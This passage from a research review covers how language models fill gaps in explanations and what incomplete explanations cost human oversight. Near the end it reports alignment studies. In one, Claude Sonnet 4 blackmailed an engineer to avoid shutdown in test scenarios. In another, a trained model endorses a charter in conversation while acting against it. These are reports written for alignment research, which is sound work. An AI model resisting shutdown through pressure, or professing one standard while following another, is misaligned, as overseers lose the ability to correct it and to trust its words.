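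4. Isabelle checks the proof. If every line is correct, the explanation counts as valid.
5. If a line fails, the model receives that line, the error message and the sentences involved. It drops any sentences the proof does not need, revises the rest or adds new ones, and returns to step 1. This can happen up to ten times.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The worker wrote that the lady is looking through a photo album, "which is a type of book", but the proof failed because the premise mentions a woman, not a lady.

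The model rewrote the explanation as two sentences, the first stating that a woman can be called a lady and the second that photo albums are books. That failed too, since nothing connected perusing an album with being "with" one. In the next round, the model added that a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book. The proof then ran:

1. A woman is perusing a photo album. (premise)
2. So she is with the photo album. (third sentence of the explanation)
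3. She is a lady. (first sentence)
4. The photo album is a book. (second sentence)
5. So a lady is with a book. (hypothesis)

The third sentence almost restates the pair as a rule, much as "implies" did in the truck explanation. It also differs from its translation. The English sentence already states that the woman is with a book, which would make the second sentence redundant. The formula states only that she is with the album, so the proof needs the second sentence. Isabelle checks the formulas but not whether they match the English.

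### Valid explanations before and after

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved system, Faithful-Refiner. The model now analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it. Isabelle then runs several automatic provers to search for a proof, and the model drafts one only if they fail. To guide the draft, a program works out what else follows from the explanation. For example, if rain makes the grass wet and wet grass keeps children from playing outside, then rain keeps them from playing outside.

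Both papers used 100 explanations from each dataset. The percentages that counted as valid before and after refinement were:

| System and language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39 → 89 | 10 → 79 | 9 → 56 |
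| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

Averaged over four language models, Faithful-Refiner's final share was higher than Explanation-Refiner's by 29.5 percentage points on e-SNLI, 51.5 on QASC and 41.25 on WorldTree.

Feedback about which step failed matters a great deal for long explanations. When GPT-4o was told only that a proof had failed, not where, the final share on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

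The QASC results include some real gaps. One explanation uses two facts, that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus, to conclude that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. QASC limits explanations to two facts, so this one could not also include the premise that an envelope is a type of coating. Faithful-Refiner added this premise in one round, which completed the proof.

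Long explanations remain the hardest to repair. WorldTree explanations have up to 16 sentences, and even the best combination left 27% of them unproved. Each successful repair took an average of 25 calls to DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 10 for e-SNLI.

### Failed proofs without a gap

The "before" figures are a poor measure of how many explanations have gaps. With the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, Explanation-Refiner accepted 25% of the original e-SNLI explanations and Faithful-Refiner accepted 41%, while people in the human audit found 63% valid. For WorldTree, people found 39% valid and the systems accepted 2% to 9%. The samples differ, and people read loose wording charitably, but Quan and colleagues also attribute many of the early failures to badly formed formulas. GPT-4's final figure on WorldTree, 37%, is only about the share that people had accepted without repairs.

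Another experiment supports this. Explanation-Refiner reached 7% on e-SNLI when Llama2-70b performed all the language model tasks, and 65% when GPT-4 did the translation and Llama2 the rest.

One e-SNLI pair shows two ways a good explanation can fail. The premise describes a bartender dressed in all black, and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The worker explained, "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black." The model translated this as *some* bartender is a person wearing black. The translated hypothesis follows from that claim alone, but the model also tried to prove that this bartender was the one in the premise. Isabelle rejected that step, so the explanation counted as invalid because of the model's bad proof.

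In the next version, a person "wearing" black is in black. The proof failed because the premise has "dressed", which the model had translated with a different symbol. The model replaced "wearing" with "dressed", and the proof succeeded. In strict logic, the link between the two words could count as a missing premise, but no reader would need it stated.

### Successful proofs with a false premise

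A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but the axioms may still be false. People therefore checked the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had refined with the 2024 system. They found no false sentences in e-SNLI or WorldTree. In QASC, one explanation from each model contained a false sentence (2.27% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's). One of these sentences was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods. Some explanations, mostly in WorldTree, only repeated the premise and hypothesis.

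That check covered the English sentences, but a true sentence can be translated into a false formula. For one WorldTree item, Faithful-Refiner had to prove that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. The explanation includes the true statement that natural disasters *can* cause animals to leave an environment. The formula for this statement means that whenever there is a natural disaster, every animal leaves every environment. The proof used that formula, and the explanation counted as valid.

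Faithful-Refiner has two safeguards. In the first, the language model checks words such as "all" and "some" in the formulas against its world knowledge. In the second, Isabelle tries to prove a falsehood from the axioms. If it succeeds, the axioms contradict one another and could be used to prove anything, so the model has to revise them. Neither safeguard caught the formula about animals, which is false but does not contradict the other axioms.

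The number of successful proofs doesn't reveal such errors. Without the check on "all" and "some", DeepSeek-V3's final shares changed by no more than three points and rose on two of the three datasets. Yet people who read a sample of its translations found errors of this kind in 16% of those for e-SNLI, 35% for QASC and 38% for WorldTree. The paper compares these figures with 10%, 25% and 31%. (Its table gives those as results for Explanation-Refiner, but the text treats the comparison as showing the effect of the check.)

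Quan and colleagues also translated the formulas back into English and measured how close each translation was in meaning to the original sentence, with 1 meaning identical. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree. The measure is lenient, since a translation of "The boy is inside of the building" that left out the building still scored 0.81.

### Training on completed explanations

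Quan and colleagues do not train a model on the repaired explanations in either paper, so their results do not show whether the repairs would improve training.

Researchers have trained models on explanations that people had made more complete. Dalvi and colleagues trained their own models on EntailmentBank, and *Entailer* (2022) describes another system that learned single inference steps from the dataset's 1,313 training questions, then answered questions from other datasets without further training. But to measure the effect of completeness, researchers would also need to train the same model on the unrepaired explanations of the same questions.

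Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner could supply such pairs, although 100 explanations per dataset are too few. Repairing 10,000 e-SNLI explanations would take roughly 100,000 language model calls, at about 10 per explanation. The comparison would still mix the effect of completeness with that of wording, because the model rewrites each explanation as it repairs it. The gain might also be small for a capable model, which does not need premises such as "a woman can be called a lady" spelled out.

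## Can a language model fill in the missing steps?

A language model can write many of the steps that people leave out, and training on the completed solutions has usually raised scores on mathematics tests. In one experiment, a model's average score rose from 43.87% to 49.74% after another model filled the gaps in its training data. But a model that is given the next line or the final answer may write a step that only appears to lead to it, and the checks against this are weak.

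### Working back from the answer

The idea goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They wanted a model to learn step-by-step reasoning from datasets that had thousands of answers but almost no explanations. Their method is a loop:

1. The model sees a few questions with explanations, then writes an explanation and an answer for each training question.
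2. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
3. The researchers keep every explanation that ends in the right answer and discard the rest.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the explanations they kept, and return to step 1 with the new model.

The training data leave out the hint from step 2, so the model trains as if it had found the reasoning unaided. Without rationalization, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails.

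The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions in CoS-E and ECQA, it scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop but no rationalization, and 72.5% with both. The corresponding scores on GSM8K were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K because GPT-J could rarely write a solution that reached the correct answer, even when given that answer. It supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems, compared with 8.5% for CommonsenseQA.

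Crowd workers who compared some of the resulting explanations with the human ones in CoS-E were 74% more likely to prefer the model's. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and they don't take it as evidence that GPT-J explained as well as a person can.

### Steps invented to reach a known answer

Reaching the right answer is a weak test of reasoning. The answer to the baker's problem is 27 bags. A model that already has this answer could write, "There are 12 trays and 15 burnt rolls, and 12 + 15 = 27." This is nonsense, but it would pass the filter in step 3. A random guess on a question with five options would also pass a fifth of the time.

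Zelikman and colleagues found that some explanations with correct answers discussed the topic without giving a reason for the answer. Others stated that the answer must have the property the question asked about, and that the correct option had it. The e-SNLI worker who wrote that leaning over a truck "implies" touching it did much the same.

Training on such explanations can make a model worse. When the researchers sampled more varied explanations to get more training data, the model more often reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and models trained on those explanations were consistently worse. The researchers left open how to filter out bad reasoning.

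Bayes' rule shows why knowing the answer encourages this. For question x, reasoning r and answer y,

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

A model given the answer is therefore more likely to generate reasoning that it might have written without the answer (high p(r | x)) and that makes the answer likely (high p(y | x, r)). The formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid, and the sentence about trays and burnt rolls makes 27 as likely as a correct solution does.

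An expert's solution makes it harder for a model to invent steps, because the model also has to reach the expert's intermediate results, but a model can still invent them. Suppose the baker's solution jumps from 96 rolls to 81. A model could fill the gap with "96 − 12 − 3 = 81". The arithmetic is right, 12 and 3 both come from the problem, and the next line follows, but the step makes no sense because it subtracts the number of trays and the size of a bag from a number of rolls.

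### Finding gaps and filling them

*Mind the Gap* (the mathematics paper) is mainly about CoT-Bridge, a model that finds and fills gaps in worked solutions. It learned from genuine steps, which is its main protection against making steps up. To create the training data, the researchers took solutions with at least six steps from ScaleQuestMath, a collection of about a million detailed solutions. They deleted one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps and one to three from longer ones, always keeping the last step. They left about a fifth of the solutions intact so that the model would learn not to add steps to complete solutions.

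This gave 588,000 training examples, each pairing an incomplete solution with the deleted steps and their positions. After fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B takes a solution with numbered steps and outputs either the position and text of each missing step or a statement that none is missing.

On 10,000 test solutions made the same way, 78.02% of the positions CoT-Bridge predicted were right (precision), and it found 78.37% of the positions where steps had been deleted (recall). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model ten times the size, scored about 34% on both measures when prompted to do the task without being trained for it.

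CoT-Bridge's accuracy on these gaps was probably nearer 98%. A method that proposes a step at every position must find every gap, but that method's recall was only 79.64%. This is probably because the averages count solutions without gaps as zero, even when a model correctly leaves them alone. If so, CoT-Bridge's score of 78.37% is almost the highest possible.

Finding deleted steps may be much easier than finding the gaps people leave, which are probably less abrupt. CoT-Bridge may also add steps whether or not any are missing, since four in five of its training solutions had a gap. It made about 1.9 insertions per solution in NuminaMath, which comes from exams, competitions and online forums, and 1.8 in MetaMathQA, which is mostly model-written.

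### What the inserted steps did for training

The researchers trained two models on the original and completed versions of both collections, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B trained on NuminaMath gained the most from the completed version, with its average score rising from 43.87% to 49.74%. Nearly half of that gain comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the score rose by 15.63 points. The average gain on the other five tests was 3.9 points.

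To find out whether the positions mattered, the researchers also trained a model to write a missing step at a given position, and had it insert steps at random positions. The averages for the other three combinations of model and data, in percent, were:

| Model and training data | Original | Random positions | Predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | 33.06 | 34.44 |
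| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | 44.37 | 45.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87 | 53.51 | 56.26 |

Inserting steps at random positions produced none of the gain in the first row, about half in the second and about a fifth in the third. With Llama on NuminaMath, random insertion raised the AMC23 score from 20.00% to 33.75%, close to the 35.63% for predicted positions, and did slightly better than prediction on olympiad problems. Some random insertions must have landed on real gaps by chance, so these figures may overstate the effect of the added text alone.

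The prompted 72-billion-parameter model is further evidence that inserted steps can help without being accurately placed. It was poor at finding where steps had been deleted, but its insertions still raised Llama's average on NuminaMath by 4.54 points, compared with 5.87 for CoT-Bridge. On MetaMathQA, they lowered the average by about 2 points. Both the prompted model and CoT-Bridge come from the Qwen family, which is strong in mathematics, so Llama may have learned from their writing style as well as from the completed arguments.

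Filling in missing steps also helped when a language model had written the solutions. CoT-Bridge completed training solutions written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which raised the average score of the model trained on them from 55.23% to 58.25%, so the benefit is not limited to steps that people omit. The benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives a reward for right answers. Afterwards, the model first trained on the completed NuminaMath scored 63.98%, compared with 60.88% for the one first trained on the original.

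One ablation casts doubt on the size of all these differences. When the researchers removed the insertions near the end of NuminaMath solutions, which were only 1.9% of the total, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average fell from 56.26% to 53.22%, a loss of nearly the whole gain. Such a small share of the steps is unlikely to have had so large an effect. More plausibly, scores vary by a few points between training runs.

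Another model scored the quality of each inserted step from 0 to 1. In NuminaMath, 83.51% of CoT-Bridge's steps scored at least 0.9 and 2.08% scored below 0.1. Removing the steps that scored below 0.1 lowered the average by 1.22 points, although removing harmful steps should have raised it. The bad steps may have been too few to matter, or the scoring model may have failed to identify them. The results vary too much between runs to tell which explanation is right.

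### Rewriting an expert's solution from the inside

CoT-Bridge keeps the original lines and adds to them. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduces Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), in which a model instead rewrites the whole solution in its own words and then learns from the result.

In DAIL, a language model rewrites expert solutions to fill in "didactic shortcuts", the steps an expert omits for the sake of a human reader. In one geometry problem, for example, the expert assumes an angle is acute, and the rewritten solution proves it. But the rewriting can introduce "rationalization shortcuts", which are inadequate steps towards a result the model has already seen. In another example, the model derives a number with an irrational part and drops that part to reach the known answer. DAIL therefore trains on the rewritten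 solutions in a way meant to discourage such steps.

Two copies of the same model take part in the rewriting. The student sees only the problem. The teacher also sees the expert's solution, with instructions to work everything out as if for the first time and never to mention what it has seen. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the teacher can write the new solution alone. Reasoning models such as Qwen3 kept referring to the expert's solution and checked their own work less, so for them the two copies share the writing:

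1. The student proposes the next token.
2. The teacher calculates its own probability for that token. If this is at least 0.8, the token stays.
3. If not, the teacher chooses the token.

Sharing keeps the text close to what the student would write without help, so p(r | x) stays high, while the teacher steers the text towards the expert's argument. At thresholds of 0.99 and above, more of the rewritten solutions were correct, but they again often cited the "reference solution".

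On competition problems, the rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals. Reasoning models write far more than that, so Mendes and colleagues cut their solutions off after 256 tokens, which is less than a page. Qwen3 was therefore trained only on the openings of solutions, and its training data didn't include any gaps that came later in an expert's proof.

### A loss that penalizes jumping to known results

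Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the student every token of the rewritten solution, including the bad steps. DAIL minimizes a different quantity, averaged over all problems x and rewritten solutions r:

L(θ) = Σₜ [ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) − γ · KL(pₜ ‖ nₜ) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of r, and the terms are:

- pₜ is the student's probability distribution for token t, given the problem and the part of r that comes before. Training changes only this distribution, through the parameters θ.
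- qₜ is the teacher's distribution, given the expert's solution as well.
- nₜ is the distribution of a "negative reference", another frozen copy of the model that sees the problem and a bare list of results from the expert's solution.
- KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log[p(v)/q(v)], summed over every possible token v, measures how far p is from q. It is zero when they are identical.
- γ sets the strength of the penalty. Mendes and colleagues chose 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 1 on 100 other problems.

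The first KL term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference. For the baker's problem, the negative reference would receive the answer, 27, and the numbers 12, 8, 96, 15, 81 and 3, with no operations or reasons. A model given only this information tends to jump from one number to the next.

The strength of the push is easy to work out. At any one position, the loss is lowest when

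p(v) ∝ [q(v) / n(v)^γ]^(1/(1−γ))

Suppose that after "96" the only choices are to write out the subtraction or to jump straight to 81. The teacher gives the subtraction a probability of 70%, and the negative reference gives it 20%. With γ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 75%, slightly above the teacher's 70%. If the teacher and the negative reference are equally likely to jump, the penalty changes nothing. The loss can therefore discourage a shortcut only if a model takes it more often when it has the results without the reasoning.

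### Results from about a thousand expert solutions

DAIL is meant for problems that a model cannot solve, where reinforcement learning has almost no right answers to reward. The first training set has 417 problems from the 1985 to 2023 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, with solutions from a community website. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed each problem 32 times. The second set has 669 olympiad problems that require proofs, with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team.

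Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on the contest solutions made it worse. Du and colleagues had similarly disappointing results with competition mathematicians' detailed solutions. STaR's rationalization also made Qwen worse. Mendes and colleagues conclude that on problems this hard, a model that knows only the final answer cannot write valid reasoning that leads to it.

DAIL helped, but only when the model had many attempts. The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct:

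| Test | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@128, before | Pass@128, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The trained model was no better than the original with one attempt per problem, but with 128 attempts it solved seven more AIME problems, five more BeyondAIME problems and 17 more IMO-AnswerBench problems. This gain is useful when someone can check the answers, but it doesn't mean the model answers correctly more often. More varied answers also give a model more chances to be right by luck, particularly on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

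Mendes and colleagues tested parts of the loss on BeyondAIME, with these results for pass@128:

| Training | Pass@128 |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 46.0% |
| Without the penalty | 44.0% |
| None | 41.0% |
| Imitating the negative reference | 38.1% |

As the theory predicts, learning to jump between known results lowered the score, and penalizing such jumps raised it. But the penalty raised the score by only two problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from learning to match the teacher.

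Filling in an expert's missing steps was not enough by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewritten solutions did worse than training with the full loss, both with one attempt and with 128. The fine-tuned model also scored very high on the training problems but poorly on new ones, which suggests that it had learned the shortcuts along with the reasoning.

The main benefit for the reasoning models was speed. After training on the 669 proofs, Qwen3 needed about half as many tokens to match its earlier pass@128. Training on the output of a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, known as distillation, worked about as well as DAIL. With a limit of 512 tokens, DAIL scored 18% and distillation scored 15%. With a limit of 4,096, DAIL scored 49% and distillation scored 55%.

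A model also has to be capable enough to complete the expert's argument. DAIL did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24.0%. A version of Llama already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces improved from 45% to 57%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

As with other rewriting, the effect of filling gaps is mixed with the effects of changing the wording, order and length. Mendes and colleagues also did not measure how many gaps the expert solutions had or how many remained after rewriting.

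### Terse reasons from telecom engineers

Experts outside mathematics also write reasons that may be too short for a model to learn from. Engineers who want to correct a mobile-network standard submit a form to 3GPP, the organization that maintains these standards. The form shows the old and new wording and has boxes for the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted the contents of 189,904 approved forms to teach models to find weaknesses in the standards.

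The engineers mostly wrote short statements without reasoning. Fine-tuning on these alone lowered performance on a task where the model sees a revision and must state the weakness that prompted it. Dong and colleagues therefore gave language models the complete form, including the engineer's reason, and asked for a fuller explanation that reached the same conclusion. Training on these longer explanations raised performance. Using several versions of each explanation helped more than using one, up to a point, and stronger models wrote more useful versions.

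The final model, based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, found the weakness behind about 148 of 200 revisions within five attempts, compared with 60 for the original model. The improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the fuller explanations, because the model had also trained on the standards themselves. GPT-4o judged the answers and had also written some of the training explanations, so it may have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

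Dong and colleagues had no equivalent of DAIL's penalty. They relied on instructions to keep the answer consistent, and their own example shows how this can fail. The engineer's form concerns a data field that could not be given security protection, and its summary of the change states that the field is defined inside a container called anyExt. The fuller version says that being inside anyExt is the problem and that the field should move out of it. This appears to reverse the engineer's correction, but it comes with a plausible argument about security. A reader who did not know the standard would probably find the longer text more convincing.

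### Telling a model which gaps to look for

A model can also look for gaps in its own explanations if the prompt describes them. *GIER* (Dewri, 2025) tested this without any training. For e-SNLI, the prompt describes five kinds of reasoning that an explanation might lack, such as inferences from the meaning of words or from what a pronoun refers to. The model explains its label, scores the explanation from 0 to 10 for each kind of gap, gives reasons for the scores and revises the explanation. It repeats this up to five times.

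Dewri used 100 sentence pairs, including 75 that GPT-4.1 had labeled wrongly in an earlier test. Without the descriptions, GPT-4.1's output covered 62% of the reasoning steps in the human explanations. Adding the descriptions to the first prompt raised coverage to 75%, but it fell to 71% after the revisions. The revisions helped three other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose coverage rose from 50% to 75%. GPT-4.1's labels did not improve, with 57% correct at the start and 55% at the end.

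The measure is generous. It counts a step as covered even if the model mentions it only to reject it, and it also counts the text the model writes about each kind of gap, which creates more chances of a match. The human explanations have gaps too, so a perfect match could still leave steps out.

GIER has no outside check on the revised explanations. Dewri warns of "hallucinated compliance", in which a model writes something that appears to close a gap but is wrong. This is a risk whenever the same model fills a gap and checks whether it is closed.

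### Reasoning for experts who give no reasons

In the extreme case, an expert supplies a decision with no explanation. A program that plays poker almost perfectly, for example, calculates how often to fold, call or raise but doesn't explain why. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write the missing reasoning for such programs and then learn from it.

For each position in a game, the model sees a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never", and writes eight explanations. Each explanation z receives the score

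Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

where x is the position and y the expert's action. The second term comes from the model's own attempts at the position without the description. A positive Δ means that the explanation makes the expert's action more probable. Yang and colleagues train on the two best explanations for each position, provided that their scores are positive. STaR's filter only separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas this one measures how much the reasoning helps.

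The explanations helped the model play. One experiment tested it on a small poker game with card ranks that had never appeared in training. The score was how much a perfect opponent could win, so lower is better. LeAct scored 0.716, compared with 2.110 for imitating the expert's actions without reasoning and 2.071 for training on the model's own unaided reasoning. Choosing explanations at random instead of by Δ also gave worse results.

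Δ, like simulatability, also rises when an explanation simply states the answer, so a high Δ does not guarantee that an explanation is valid. For this reason, Yang and colleagues hid the exact probabilities from the model. They found that explanations that quoted those probabilities anyway had lower scores on average. But hiding the numbers did not always prevent copying. In a variant that trained on the model's own choice of action instead of the expert's, 93.6% of the explanations repeated the expert's strategy word for word, and the model played much worse.

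Yang and colleagues also leave out a factor that would count against hindsight. In their derivation, the full weight of an explanation is e^Δ multiplied by

p(z | x) / p(z | x, y)

This ratio is small when the model would write the explanation only if given the action. They omit the ratio because it is hard to compute, and argue that it differs little between explanations of the same action. DAIL's shared writing addresses this problem, since the student that proposes each token is not given the solution.

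One explanation that passed the filter shows why the omission could matter. It gives two sensible reasons to fold: the player's card does not pair with the card on the table, and the opponent's bet suggests a stronger hand. Its conclusion, in the last sentence, is that the player should lean towards folding, sometimes call and rarely raise, which is nearly the description from the prompt. Some of the explanation's Δ may come from that sentence. Scoring the explanation again without its conclusion, or with the conclusion altered as in RORA, would show how much the reasons contribute.

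## What do incomplete explanations cost human oversight?

An explanation that leaves out a step can still support the right label, but the missing step may be the standard of judgement that a person is trying to teach. The model then has to guess how to treat the next case. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that fuller explanations often help, although language models wrote most of the explanations tested.

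### One label, several rules

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their prescribed painkiller isn't working, and it replies, "Double your dose tonight." A reviewer marks the reply unacceptable "because it gives medical advice". The label is right, but the explanation doesn't say what is wrong with giving medical advice. Any of these rules would fill the gap:

- Rule A: a reply must never give medical advice.
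- Rule B: a reply must never advise someone to change a prescribed treatment.
- Rule C: a reply may give medical advice only if it also sends the person to a doctor or pharmacist.

All three reject the original reply, but they disagree about others:

| Reply | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Double your dose tonight." | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| "Clean the blister and cover it." | Reject | Accept | Reject |
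| "Double your dose tonight, and ask your pharmacist about it tomorrow." | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "Stop running and see a doctor about that chest pain." | Reject | Accept | Accept |

Each rule is a missing premise m for which x, r, m ⊨ y. Any of them is enough to justify the label, but an explanation meant to convey a standard is complete only when every rule that fits it gives the same labels on the cases the model will be given. A reviewer who had rule C in mind could get a model that follows rule A and won't refer someone with chest pain to a doctor, and no one could detect the mistake from the original label or explanation.

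More labels would help, but k accept-or-reject labels can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes at least ten, even if the reviewer picks the most informative cases. The explanation "because it tells someone to change a prescribed dose" points to rule B immediately, though it doesn't settle exceptions, such as a reply that repeats what the person's own doctor said.

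### Training on examples that fit two rules

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created this kind of ambiguity on purpose. Their models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run, and could do so either to maximize profit or to follow a written charter with seven clauses. The researchers first trained models on documents describing one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

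When the rules later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been given documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if the documents were about profit. The examples were the same in both cases, so the documents determined which rule the model learned from the examples.

The effect weakened sharply when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. If a person explains a standard only in general terms, a few careless labels could plausibly make a model much less likely to follow it.

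Asking the model about its standard did not reveal the change. In conversation, the model that followed the charter and the one that had mostly abandoned it endorsed the charter at about the same rate. In another experiment, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then made the profitable choice anyway.

### Written demonstrations

When a demonstration shows only what to do, the reader has to infer why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of including the reasons in demonstrations. The Anthropic researchers were trying to stop the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions in test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

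The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate of unethical actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

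The instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole gain. The experiment still shows that reasons can matter a great deal. But a language model wrote both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show how much is missing from demonstrations that people write.

### Step-by-step marks

A reviewer can also mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Lightman and colleagues established this method for language models in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human marks on solutions to about 12,000 mathematics problems. They used the marks to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new solutions.

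A missing step makes a reviewer's mark ambiguous because the mark doesn't include the reviewer's reason. If a solution to the baker's problem goes from "12 × 8 = 96" to "81 ÷ 3 = 27", one reviewer may subtract the 15 burnt rolls mentally and mark the second line correct. Another may mark it incorrect because nothing on the page leads to 81. The first is judging whether the line is true and the second whether the solution supports it, but the marks used to train a model don't show which standard each reviewer applied.

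Researchers now often have language models produce the marks. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and used the majority decision for each mark. These marks agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, up from 76% with a single check. The researchers then trained one process reward model to give marks alone and another to explain each mark before giving it.

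The explanations slightly reduced accuracy at finding the first mistake in a solution, with a score of 65.7 compared with 67.5 for marks alone. But the overall verdicts of the model that explained its marks worked better as rewards for training another model. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for its solutions using those verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% using verdicts from the model that gave marks alone. It scored higher on all six tests, although on two of them the difference was a single problem.

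*ScalePRM* and *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) both test model-written reasons. In the second study, a model that wrote out its checking before giving marks outperformed models that only gave marks, despite training on just 1% of PRM800K's labels. People had supplied no reasons, but this seems to have done little harm. Mathematics may be an unusually easy case, because a model has already learned a great deal about what makes a calculation correct and less about a reviewer's own standards.

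### Reasons for preferring one reply

In a preference judgement, a person compares two replies and says which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) collected these judgements from more than 6,400 annotators, who had to justify each choice in one or two sentences totalling 10 to 50 words. A remark like "The first reply is clearer" would be typical in a justification of that length, but it leaves out how much accuracy the annotator would give up for clarity.

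The usual training method does not use the reason at all. A reward model gives the two replies scores R₁ and R₂, and the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the choices that people actually made more probable. Two annotators who prefer the same reply for opposite reasons have the same effect.

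Reasons can also be part of the training objective. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people could select reasons, such as "safe clearance", for preferring one path for a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles. A model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, with a weight of 0.2 on the error for reasons. The robot reached its goal 77.5% of the time after training with the learned human reward, compared with 67.5% without it. This comparison measures the effect of all the human feedback, not of the reasons alone.

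Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected written reasons for a harder kind of judgement. An AI agent with access to someone's emails and calendar has to write a message without revealing private details or omitting useful ones. Annotators compared two messages, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choice. The researchers then rewarded small models in two ways. One reward came from a model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. The other came from an untrained model that read all the annotations for the same task, including the written reasons. The shares of messages with neither a leak nor an omission were:

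| Model | Before training | Reward learned from labels | Reward from reading labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The second reward, which used the annotations, worked better for all three models, but the written reasons were only one difference between the two rewards. The second also used the omission labels and had annotations for the exact task. A fair test of the reasons would remove only the reasons.

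The annotations also made automatic judges more consistent. Agreement among four leading models about which messages leaked information rose from 0.47 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here too, the models were given labels and reasons together.

Some gaps in oversight arise because annotators don't see all the relevant information. They agreed poorly about omissions (0.12), partly because omissions were rare. They also saw only the two messages, not the long record of emails and other data behind them, so they largely judged what was missing from one message by comparing it with the other. They could easily miss a detail that neither message included, however carefully they explained their choice.

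### Rubrics and written policies

Rubrics and behavior policies state a standard directly, so graders and models don't have to infer it from examples. But these documents can also have gaps. A rubric might list "clarity" without defining how clear a response must be, and a policy might ban medical advice without specifying whether that includes advice on treating a blister.

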